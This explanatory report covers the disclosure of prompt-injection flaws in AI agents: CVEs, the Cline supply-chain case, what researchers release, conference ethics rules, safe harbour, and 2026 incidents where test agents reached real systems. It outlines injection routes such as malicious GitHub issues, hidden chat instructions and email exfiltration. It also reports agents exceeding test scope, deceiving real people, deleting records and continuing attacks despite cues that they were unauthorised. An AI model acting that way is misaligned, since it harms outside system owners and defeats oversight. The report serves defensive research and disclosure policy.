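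Other teams also found flaws in the same product, which strengthens the evidence for a shared fault beyond Meged's three findings. The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security bypassed the check on who could trigger the action. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days in January and kept hardening the action through the spring. Tenable (2026) reported another way to run commands in February, and Microsoft (2026) found that the action could expose secrets when it read untrusted content. CodeAnt AI's finding concerned a still later version. That five teams found serious problems in one tool suggests that it has too much power while handling untrusted text, although a popular product also attracts more testers.

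OpenAI's fix was narrower than Google's but also changed the workflow's design. The workflow had let a less trusted stage leave material that a more privileged stage treated as instructions, so OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. Meged's preference for Google's and OpenAI's approach is plausible but largely untested, because nobody has yet published a comparable series of attacks on their redesigned systems.

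### Advisories and CVEs

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Security teams can search for it, and scanning tools can match it to the versions a company has installed. Many large vendors assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the vendor that decides whether a finding is a flaw often also decides whether it gets a number.

Injection flaws receive CVEs inconsistently. EchoLeak received one. PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI* notes that Google's advisory had none when it appeared on 24 April, despite the maximum severity score. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* later lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid the researcher Aonan Guan for injection flaws in tools connected to GitHub but did not publish advisories or assign CVEs.

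The examples suggest that an injection finding is most likely to get a CVE number when it concerns a named product, crosses a security boundary and has a specific repair. "Versions of this program before 0.39.1 ignore the list of permitted commands" meets these conditions, even if an attacker exploits the flaw through prompt injection. "This model sometimes obeys emails" is a poor fit for the system because there is no affected version or corrected one to list. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and Guan's cases show that vendors don't always follow it.

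A missing advisory matters more when customers have to install the fix themselves. If the mail assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the fix reaches every user automatically, though users might still want to know whether someone could have read their mail before the fix. Gemini CLI's action fetches the latest version by default, but customers can pin it to an older one for stability. Those who do remain exposed even after the vendor has fixed the flaw and paid the finder, and without an advisory they have no particular reason to update.

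Severity scores can also mislead. Google's 10.0 uses CVSS version 3.1, RyotaK's 7.8 uses version 4.0, and LayerX scored its own discovery. Ranking the three flaws by score would mean comparing results from different formulas and different scorers.

### When the researcher publishes

Ninety days is a common disclosure deadline, though many repairs to agents take much less time. Anthropic's core fix for the flaw RyotaK reported took four days. According to trackr.live, Microsoft reported its finding on 29 April 2026 and Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* dates Pillar Security's first report to Google to 16 April, eight days before the advisory and patches.

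All of these were changes to software around the model. No deadline is long enough for a vendor to fix the model itself, so it makes more sense for a researcher to ask the vendor to close a particular route from the attacker's text to the harm by a set date, and then to say what weakness remains.

Vendors may also fix some of the reported flaws before others. In March 2026, the security company Oasis published Cloudy Day, a chain of three flaws in Claude.ai and Anthropic's website. The first let a link open a chat with hidden instructions already in it. The second let an attacker make Claude upload data from the victim's earlier conversations to the attacker's account. The third, in the website's redirects, helped disguise the link. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports that Anthropic had fixed the first flaw when Oasis published and was still working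 on the other two.

Publishing while two of the three flaws were unfixed was less reckless than it sounds, because the full chain needed all three and Anthropic had already fixed the one that delivered the instructions. But a redirect flaw can also help ordinary phishing, and another injection might have used the same route to send data out. Whether the early date was justified depends on how soon the remaining fixes were due and what users could do with the warning in the meantime.

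The public may not learn how a flaw was fixed. The security company Radware described ZombieAgent, a set of attacks on ChatGPT that included theft through an email, instructions that persisted in the chatbot's memory, and spread to other people. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware said OpenAI had fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 but did not explain how.

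Vendors can have a good reason not to describe a fix because, as Meged's experience shows, a patch can point an attacker to the next weak spot. But without any description, a customer can't tell whether OpenAI stopped the injection, restricted the memory or blocked one way of sending data out. Vendors could at least name the affected stage and say whether the change prevents the attack or only makes it less likely, without publishing the filter's rules.

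Withholding the vendor's name leaves readers with even less information. On 13 March 2026, Rein Security reported a chain of flaws in a large retailer's AI shopping assistant. Rein published its findings 125 days later, on 16 July, when the retailer had still not fixed the flaws, according to Rein. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, might have removed those reasons.

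Leaving the retailer unnamed makes the flaws harder for criminals to find, but shoppers don't know which assistant to avoid. The deadline led to publication, but the retailer faces little of the public pressure that usually helps make a deadline effective. Independent researchers also can't check Rein's claims, which is a real weakness because Rein sells protection for AI agents and used the case to argue that a competing approach is inadequate.

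### What happened at Cline

The usual account of the Cline case makes disclosure look dangerous, but it gets the order of the attack wrong. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that Khan published the flaw on 9 February and that an unknown person exploited it eight days later. Both of these events happened.

Khan's report described how anyone with a GitHub account could take over Cline's automated job by posting a malicious bug report, then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The table combines his timeline with the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) and an investigation in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026).

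| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the vulnerable job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan sends a private report through GitHub and an email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan tries a developer and then the chief executive; neither replies |
| 28 January | An unknown person posts a malicious bug report on Cline's project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
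| 7 February | Khan's last email brings only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable jobs and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | Khan passes on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced them all |
| 17 February | Someone uses a credential that Cline had missed to publish an altered version |

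The attacker posted the malicious report 12 days before Khan published. Bargury found the deleted post in an archive of public GitHub activity, so others can check the date. He used an AI tool for much of the investigation, and his account of who was behind the attack is less certain than his timeline.

Khan's article therefore couldn't have given this attacker the idea, but his testing may have. He had practised on a copy of Cline's project to avoid touching the real one, but the copy was public and contained his test attacks. Bargury thinks the attacker probably found them there. Publication dates would not have mattered to someone already reading Khan's tests, but a private copy would have been safer.

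Whoever published the altered version on 17 February used a credential for npm, the registry from which programmers install the software. They did not exploit the original flaw, which Cline had removed eight days earlier. Cline had deleted the wrong credential, and npm's management page didn't show the one that was still active. The attacker had most likely stolen it before the disclosure. Khan's article may have prompted the credential's holder to use it sooner, but there is no direct evidence of that.

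The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it, and Cline found no malicious code. The AI Incident Database still lists the event as *Incident 1680*, which is reasonable because the same access could have been used to deliver malware.

Khan waited 39 days. If he had kept to a 90-day deadline, Cline might have left the job running for another 51 days, until 1 April, and at least one attacker already knew about it. The company later admitted to him that its response time was "unacceptable". A long deadline gives a vendor time to fix a flaw, but waiting didn't protect anyone here because Cline wasn't working on a fix.

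The Cline case supports a shorter deadline for vendors that don't answer, and an even shorter one when there are signs of an attack. It doesn't show that publishing full details is always the best response to silence. Cline happened to react within half an hour, but if a company had taken a week, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the documented attack in the meantime. Khan could first have published a warning that named the product and told users to stop updating, though a warning without details might not have prompted Cline to act either.

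The later mistake is a reason to keep the reporting channel open after publication. Khan had warned Cline that some credentials might still work, and Cline replied that it had finished. The company has since made two commitments that would have helped here. It promises set response times for security reports, and it says it will test whether an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

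### Legal duties to report

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe security incidents affecting a product have a similar schedule, but manufacturers have a month to submit the final report.

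Exploitation triggers the duty to notify, so a researcher's private report of an unused flaw doesn't start the deadline. If the duty had applied to Cline in early 2026, Khan's message of 1 January would probably not have required a notification. The signs of tampering and the anonymous claim in February might have, and the altered version almost certainly would have. Under Article 14 alone, Cline could have ignored Khan's report for most of those 39 days. The Act's wider duties, including having a coordinated disclosure policy and dealing with vulnerabilities without delay, start on 11 December 2027.

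The Act doesn't clearly cover every agent. Software that people install, such as a coding agent or a desktop program, fits the definition of a product fairly easily. A service used only through a website may fall outside the Act, unless it supports a product the same manufacturer sells. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of the vendor's own threat model. If criminals started using an attack like LayerX's, a vendor might therefore have to report a flaw it had already refused to fix.

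## What researchers publish and what they withhold

After reporting an attack in which an email caused a mail assistant to leak a contract, the researcher has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing the exact email would let other researchers check the claim and test new defences, but it would also let someone else send the same email to strangers.

The researcher can publish the email straight away, publish it after a delay, give it only to people who ask and have a good reason, or never release it. Researchers have the same options for the other sensitive material behind a paper, and may choose differently for each kind.

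| Material | Use to other researchers | Use to an attacker | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payloads | Repeating the attack and testing defences against it | Text that may work as it stands or with small changes | Publish payloads that no longer work and describe the rest in general terms |
| Code | Checking how the experiment ran and how it counted successes | A program that can write new payloads | Publish the test harness but not the search program |
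| Data, such as logs of every attempt | Recalculating the success rate with another denominator | A record of which ideas work | Publish the outcomes without the attack text |
| Names of affected products | Checking the claim and warning users | A target | Name the product after the fix or the deadline |

Code that searches for attacks can stay dangerous longer than a single payload because it can look for another route when the vendor closes the one the payload uses. Similarly, Happe and Cito point out that hacking agents become more harmful as the models behind them improve, even if nobody changes the code.

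Conferences can help researchers delay release. USENIX, the association that runs the USENIX Security conference, lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper. A paper submitted by the deadline of 26 August 2025 could stay unpublished until the conference opened on 12 August 2026. Release on request is harder to sustain, since someone has to judge whether each person asking is honest and keep answering email for years.

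### Openness and restraint

Published material lets outsiders check how a researcher arrived at an attack success rate. Such checks matter most when the researcher has something to sell, as Rein Security did when it withheld the retailer's name.

Defenders also need attacks to test against. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, argue that criminals will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper's description, but defenders are busy with other work and so benefit more from ready-made code. They add that most of the security field has rejected relying on secrecy because secrets are hard to keep and create a false sense of safety.

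*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Lent et al., 2025) warns that publishing tools, methods or vulnerabilities can itself help attackers. It cites a 2022 Rapid7 report, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited vulnerabilities, not all published ones. Still, it suggests that if a vendor needs a month to repair an agent, attackers may exploit a disclosed flaw before the repair is ready.

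How much withholding a payload helps depends on how long an attacker needs to rebuild it. Suppose a researcher publishes a general description of an attack, the vendor takes v more days to close the route, and an attacker takes r days to write a working payload from the description. With the payload in print, users face the attack for v days. Without it, they face the attack for v − r days, or not at all if r is longer than v. So

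days of protection from withholding = min( r, v )

If the vendor needs 30 days to fix the weakness and the attacker needs two to reconstruct the payload, withholding the payload protects users for only two days. It protects them for all 30 if the attacker needs 45. When the vendor can't fix the weakness, withholding the payload only delays attacks by r days, the time the attacker needs to reconstruct it.

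For plain-language payloads against weaker models, r is probably short. Ma and colleagues' attacker model found payloads that got past some defences within six rounds of rewriting. Against the most resistant models, r may be much longer, so withholding protects users most when the attack works on one of them. The formula also assumes a competent attacker. For someone who could copy a payload but never write one, r is unlimited, and there may be many more such people than competent attackers.

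Both sides' arguments support reporting to the vendor first, because the vendor can then close the route before the description is published. This brings v close to zero. The remaining danger comes from the model's underlying weakness and from other products that share it.

### What Gray Swan released

Gray Swan's 2026 competition used graded release, meaning its organisers gave different people different amounts of material. They first chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which produced a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues describe who received what.

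| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| The public | The evaluation kit without its attack text, and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not transfer to any closed model |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |
| Partner laboratories | All the attack data on their own models and on the open-weight models |
| The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | All the competition data |

The 95 public attacks make up 3.5% of the benchmark. Anyone can use the kit to run their own attacks and see how the judges score them. But only the small group with the data can recalculate the 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5. That group includes the two government institutes, but their staff are among the paper's co-authors, so a check by them wouldn't be fully independent.

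Choosing attacks that failed on closed models limits the harm, but the screening was fairly weak because the researchers generally ran each attack only once per model. An attack that works one time in ten would have a 90% chance of failing that single test. An attacker could also improve a public attack or try it on a model released later.

The organisers also put users of open models at the most risk. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can publish a more resistant version, but it can't update the copies that other people already run. Nobody can fix those copies quickly, which is the usual reason for withholding attacks. But attacks on Qwen aren't hard to find, because anyone can practise on a downloaded copy, so the 95 attacks probably save a capable attacker little time.

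The arrangement for laboratories has a bigger weakness, because each laboratory receives only the attacks that succeeded on its own models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models in the competition too. Anthropic received these attacks, but OpenAI would have received them only if participants had also used them successfully on a GPT model. A laboratory may therefore lack the attacks most likely to break its product. It is also unclear what Google received. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst results, but Dziemian and colleagues name only OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners.

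Without the rule, a laboratory might not take part because its competitors would receive working attacks on its models, and each extra recipient could leak them. The organisers had already rerun the strongest attacks on each partner's models for their transfer tests, so they could still have reduced the problem by giving each partner the attacks that worked on its models.

To prevent misuse, the paper describes the five most reusable attack templates only in general terms, but it prints examples of three common strategies. This division is sensible because attempts using those strategies succeeded about 4% of the time, not far above the competition's average, while the most reusable template worked across many scenarios and models.

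### Ethics rules at four conferences

The table follows Happe and Cito's comparison of the 2026 calls for papers from four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers, or that the organisers encourage something without requiring it.

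| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section on ethics | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of who may be affected | Required | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Comparison of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
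| Statement about ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Possible rejection for breaking the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CCS refers authors to USENIX's rules for details, so the two venues' policies are more similar than they appear in the table. NDSS expects authors to address possible harm from both doing and publishing their work. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section in every submission but has fewer rules about its contents.

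USENIX had the most detailed requirements in 2026. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, list the harms they had reduced and those they hadn't, and explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish. USENIX told them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. It also rejected the defence that earlier researchers had done the same thing, so an author who wants to print working payloads can't just point out that Greshake and colleagues did so in 2023.

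USENIX expects researchers who find a vulnerability to tell those responsible immediately, unless they can make a strong case for waiting. Reviewers may reject a paper if the researchers haven't done so before submitting it and can't justify the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened.

### How open science can discourage withholding

In 2026, USENIX also required an "Open Science" appendix listing the code, data and other artifacts that reviewers needed to evaluate the paper. Authors had to make these available at submission or explain why they couldn't. USENIX threatened to reject accepted papers if their authors didn't share the artifacts and had no satisfactory reason. The artifact committee's page, USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, warns of immediate rejection even after conditional acceptance. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" sharing artifacts from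 accepted papers.

The 2026 rules allowed authors to withhold an attack method to prevent misuse "before defenses are deployed". That works well for an ordinary bug, since the authors can release the code once the vendor has fixed it. With prompt injection, the vendor may have closed the route the attack used while the model still follows the payload's instructions. Authors could then disagree about whether a defence is in place, and some could argue that there may never be an adequate one.

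USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which sets out the rules for the 2027 conference, accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact, without mentioning whether defences exist. Authors can also give artifacts to reviewers in confidence and state which ones they won't make public, so reviewers can check work that later readers can't.

But the 2027 rules also make the ethics appendix optional, while keeping the open-science appendix compulsory. Authors must explain why they withhold payloads, but are only encouraged to discuss the consequences of publishing them all. Reviewers can still reject either kind of paper on ethical grounds, but an author who is unsure has a small incentive to publish the payloads, since posting a link takes less effort than defending an omission.

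USENIX has also stopped accepting papers that mainly replicate earlier results, though it invited them in 2026. It still wants authors to make replication possible, but researchers who replicate their work will have to publish elsewhere. This slightly weakens one of the best arguments for releasing everything, which is that it lets others replicate the results.

### What authors report about misuse

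Happe and Cito's audit gives some idea of what researchers did before most of these rules applied. It covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an agent that carries out hacking attacks. Happe and Cito found 35 of them through Scopus, an index of published research, and the other 19, all preprints, among the papers that cite two early studies.

They checked each paper on 11 points, taken mostly from the conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. One researcher classified the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. To check these classifications, they had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol classify the papers with the same instructions, then reviewed every disagreement themselves.

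| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Recognition of dual use, meaning that attackers could also use the work | 31 (57%) |
| Protection for the experiment, such as isolating the agent | 49 (91%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse by others | 8 (15%) |
| Source code released | 21 (39%) |
| Offensive prompts printed, without the full code | 6 (11%) |
| Code withheld or restricted for a stated security reason | 4 (7%) |
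| No statement about releasing code | 23 (43%) |
| Deliberate bypass of a model's safeguards | 9 (17%) |
| Bypass reported to the model's provider | 0 |

The gap between 57% and 15% depends partly on what counts as a concrete measure. Happe and Cito count reporting a vulnerability or a bypass, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. They don't count isolating the agent, because that protects the experiment but not the people someone else might later attack with the agent. If general advice such as hardening a system also counts, the share rises from 15% to about a third.

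They also calculate a very generous version, in which they count all 23 papers with no statement about code as deliberate withholding and assume that anyone who isolated their experiment also recognised the danger of misuse. On those assumptions, 96% recognised the danger and 70% acted on it. The true gap could be anywhere between these versions, since a team may have kept its code private out of caution without saying so.

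When a paper doesn't mention telling the provider about a bypass, the omission is just as hard to interpret. The team could have contacted the provider and left that out of the paper, and Happe and Cito describe missing information as a gap in reporting, without accusing anyone. Three papers do mention contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities, so some researchers think such contact is worth including. Other teams may not have contacted the provider because they used a familiar trick and assumed the provider knew about it, or because they didn't know where to report something between a security flaw and a content complaint.

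Peer review doesn't seem to have helped much. Discussions of ethics were about 1.5 times as common in the preprints as in the Scopus papers, though the difference could be due to chance. Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules will close the gap either, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask specifically about bypasses, the release of code and advice for defenders. USENIX has instead made its ethics appendix optional.

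Lent and colleagues found even less disclosure in research on the security of language processing. They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks such as planting hidden behaviour in a model or recovering its private data. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. For 36%, there was no usable code because the paper provided none, the link was broken or the repository was empty.

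Many of the researchers had no obvious vendor to notify. They often tested models they had trained themselves, or older public ones such as Google's BERT from 2018. Lent and colleagues think the companies behind public models should still hear about flaws, but they admit this is hard when a paper tests dozens of models, because each report takes personal contact. Some papers covered newer commercial models but didn't mention disclosure either.

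The search could also have missed disclosures, since it relied on reading the likely sections and looking for words such as "disclose" and "contact". Most of these papers predate agents, so the figures can't show how researchers who attack agents behave now. They do show that withholding code isn't the same as being cautious. None of the 80 papers reported disclosure, so defenders reading the roughly 29 without usable code got neither code nor any sign that anyone had warned a vendor.

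### A reporting checklist

Authors could prevent much of this uncertainty by reporting a few more facts. The checklist below combines the parts of a threat model with some of Happe and Cito's recommendations, including advice for defenders and a comment on future models. It also covers generality and practicality, which USENIX asks papers on machine-learning security to address. The results and dates for the mail assistant are invented.

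| Item | What to report | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that the evidence supports | A stranger who has practised on their own account can sometimes steal a contract with one email |
| Attacker | Position, knowledge, resources, goal and exclusions | Can email the user and subscribe to the product; knows the contract exists; can't see the mailbox or the user's request; has no stolen password |
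| Defences | Model version, harness, permissions, filters, approvals, monitoring and anything switched off | One dated version; can search mail and send to any address; no filters, approvals or monitoring; nothing switched off |
| Attempts | Rehearsals, final runs, successes and the denominator | 300 rehearsals, then 40 runs of the final email, with ten for each of four user requests; 7, 3, 2 and 0 successes, or 30% of runs |
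| Judging | Who or what decides that an attack worked | A program checks whether the contract reached the outside address |
| Grade of evidence | Simulation, own account, delivery to harm, strangers or criminal use | Delivery to harm, using a test mailbox that belongs to the researcher |
| Generality and practicality | Other systems tested, and the cost of an attack | No other assistant tested; $60 for rehearsals |
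| Disclosure dates | Report, reply, fix and publication | Report to the vendor and the model's developer on 2 March; vendor reproduces the attack on 9 March; fix on 30 March; publication on 31 May, as announced in the report |
| Remaining weakness | What the fix doesn't change | The user must now approve mail to new addresses; in 40 reruns, the model still tried to send the contract 11 times |
| Released material | What anyone can download | Test settings, the judging program and the outcome of every run; the paper names the product |
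| Withheld material | What, why, who can see it and when the decision will be reviewed | The email and the program that wrote it, because other products use the same model; the vendor and developer have both; defence researchers can ask; review on 30 November |
| Advice and outlook | What defenders can do, and how better models might change the risk | Require approval for new addresses; a newer model may resist the email better, or complete the theft more often if it complies |

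The separate results for each user request are more useful than the 30% average, because they tell the vendor which request to test first.

The decision to withhold the email is the most debatable entry. The vendor has closed the route, and publishing the email would let anyone check the result. But the model still tries to obey the email, and another company's assistant may use that model without requiring approval. By 30 November, the researcher should know whether the developer has improved the model and whether the email works on other products. If it no longer works anywhere, there is little reason to keep it private. Until then, a coordinating organisation could hold a copy so defence researchers could still get it if the researcher stops replying.

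## Testing live systems and notifying those affected

Testing a live agent can involve the vendor that runs it, the people whose accounts it works in, and outsiders whose sites or mail it interacts with. None of them can consent for the others.

### Whose permission a test needs

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A vendor's bug bounty may permit some of this testing, but only within its scope rules.

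If a test uses someone else's account, that person has to agree too. A volunteer who lends a mailbox to test a mail assistant should know that the assistant may send real messages or expose private ones. If the mailbox belongs to the volunteer's employer, the employer also has to agree.

A volunteer can't consent on behalf of the people who have written to them, but a successful theft could give the researcher those people's messages. Nor can the vendor authorize its agent to post on someone else's forum or log in to someone else's site. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers test only systems in scope and never intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, the researcher should stop, report it immediately and delete all copies.

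Rules for testing live systems are harder to follow with an agent because the researcher doesn't choose each step. A person testing a website can stop when they see a stranger's data, but an agent may open ten more pages before anyone reads the log. The harness therefore has to enforce the limits, for example by letting a mail assistant send only to addresses the researcher owns.

### What a researcher's own account can't prove

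A researcher can test every step of the theft using a dummy contract and two accounts of their own, one to send the malicious email and one to receive it. If something goes wrong, the assistant has no real secrets to leak. Two accounts are also enough to test whether one customer can reach another's data.

However, the researcher set up both mailboxes. Real users have years of mail and different filters, and they make requests the researcher may not think of. The test therefore can't show how often the attack would work on the vendor's customers.

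A trial with volunteers would come closer to real use. The researcher could plant the same dummy contract in each volunteer's mailbox and have the harness block all other attachments, which would reduce the risk to real correspondence. But people who know they are in a trial may check outgoing mail more carefully than usual.

### The case for safe harbour

Researchers who test without clear permission risk losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. They also describe researchers who chose less sensitive subjects or shared results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with such research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who gave up.

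They asked companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company wouldn't sue a good-faith researcher who followed its disclosure rules. In the US, it would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and waive claims under copyright law for bypassing technical protections. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and it would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had penalised for good-faith work.

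Criminals might claim to be researchers. The proposal deals with this by judging conduct afterwards, so someone who sold stolen mail would lose the protection. That works for lawsuits, but a vendor must decide whether to suspend an account while the attack is under way, when it may be unable to tell a researcher from a thief. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They admit that a company could choose only a few partners or exclude its critics. Their alternative is an appeals process, which helps only after a suspension has interrupted the work.

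"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes legal protection for good-faith research, and its most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In March 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. Existing safe harbours also covered mainly traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised account access, and left out jailbreaks. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Vendors can revise such terms at any time, so a researcher should keep a copy of the version in force on the day of the test.

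### Claims a vendor can't waive

A vendor can waive only its own claims. If a test of the mail assistant accidentally emails 50 of a volunteer's contacts, any of them could still complain, and so could their mail providers. Under the 2024 proposal, if someone else sued, the vendor would take steps to make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith, which might help in court but wouldn't stop the case.

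A company's promise doesn't protect researchers from criminal charges either. Governments would have to provide that protection. The US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a policy is easier to change than a law.

These gaps matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that only answers its user, because an agent can act on other people's systems, and the vendor's promise doesn't bind the owners of those systems.

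### Four cases from 2026

In 2026, several organisations found that agents they were testing or using had reached outside systems without the owners' permission. The table compares four cases. The security firm Irregular built the environments for Anthropic's tests and ran Google's.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Private notice | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | Three incidents, the earliest in April; a fourth in January | 24 July; August for the fourth | 27 July to Irregular and the three organisations, one of which Anthropic had not yet reached by 30 July; date unknown for the fourth | 30 July; 9 September for the fourth |
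| Google's Gemini test | May | Irregular told the laboratories in late July; date of first discovery unknown | Google contacted the affected organisations and notified authorities; dates unknown | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | Date unclear |
| AISI's test runs | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication, and other affected parties; dates unknown | 4 August |

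Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Internet access was also unintended in Google's test, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular weren't fully aligned on test procedures and safeguards.

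AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* says AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. AISI and the developers had therefore agreed to much more of what happened. GitHub and its users had not agreed to it, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, including attempts to deceive real people. It found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

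Neither organisation gave its agents clear limits. Anthropic's prompts didn't list which systems were in scope, and AISI didn't tell its agents to leave real people alone. Human testers in a bounty programme normally get such rules. In later experiments, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue an attack when given clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

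Clearer instructions would probably help, but a test shouldn't depend on the agent obeying them. AISI now plans to restrict which parts of the internet its agents can reach and to require a reason for giving them any access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that outside testers must meet new requirements before running Anthropic's unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

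### When the tester caused the harm

In these cases, the testers' agents had already entered other people's systems, and the testers held the fullest records of what the agents had done. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and needed Anthropic's records to work out what the agents had taken and which passwords to change. By contrast, a vendor that receives an ordinary vulnerability report can reproduce the flaw in its own product.

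This also changes the timetable, because a software vendor may need weeks to write a patch, but a company whose passwords have leaked should replace them the same day. OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software sets no strict publication timeline. It allows publication if, for example, the vendor agrees or someone is already exploiting the flaw. That flexibility is useful while a vendor works on a patch, but people whose systems an agent has entered should be told immediately.

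Anthropic notified the organisations three days after finding the incidents, with a weekend in between. By then, at least 88 days had passed since the earliest of the three. The January incident went unnoticed until August. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had discovered the access by the end of August and took at least ten days to tell the Australian government.

AISI detected its agents' activity on the fourth day, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. If AISI had monitored the test as it ran, it might have stopped the activity sooner. Better monitoring would probably have helped Anthropic's victims more than sending the letter faster, since most of the delay in notifying them came before anyone knew there was something to report.

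The notice has to give the recipient enough information to act. It should include the time the agent entered, the systems it reached, anything it copied or changed, and any accounts or files it left behind. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users those agents had contacted.

Deciding whom to notify can be difficult. Anthropic initially counted three affected organisations, but one of its models had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The owners of those systems need to know even if the agent took nothing, because they have to check their machines. In September, Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

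Early accounts may also be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's July post described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and database access but not the deletion, which probably matters more to the database's owner than what the model believed.

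Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the set that contained the January incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Disclosing early was still the right choice, because it let the organisations start repairs and the July post had warned that details might change.

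Because the tester holds the logs, outsiders also need a way to check its account. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to staff, who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a review by METR. Such reviews depend on what the company provides. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that METR had only partial access to company data when it investigated an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

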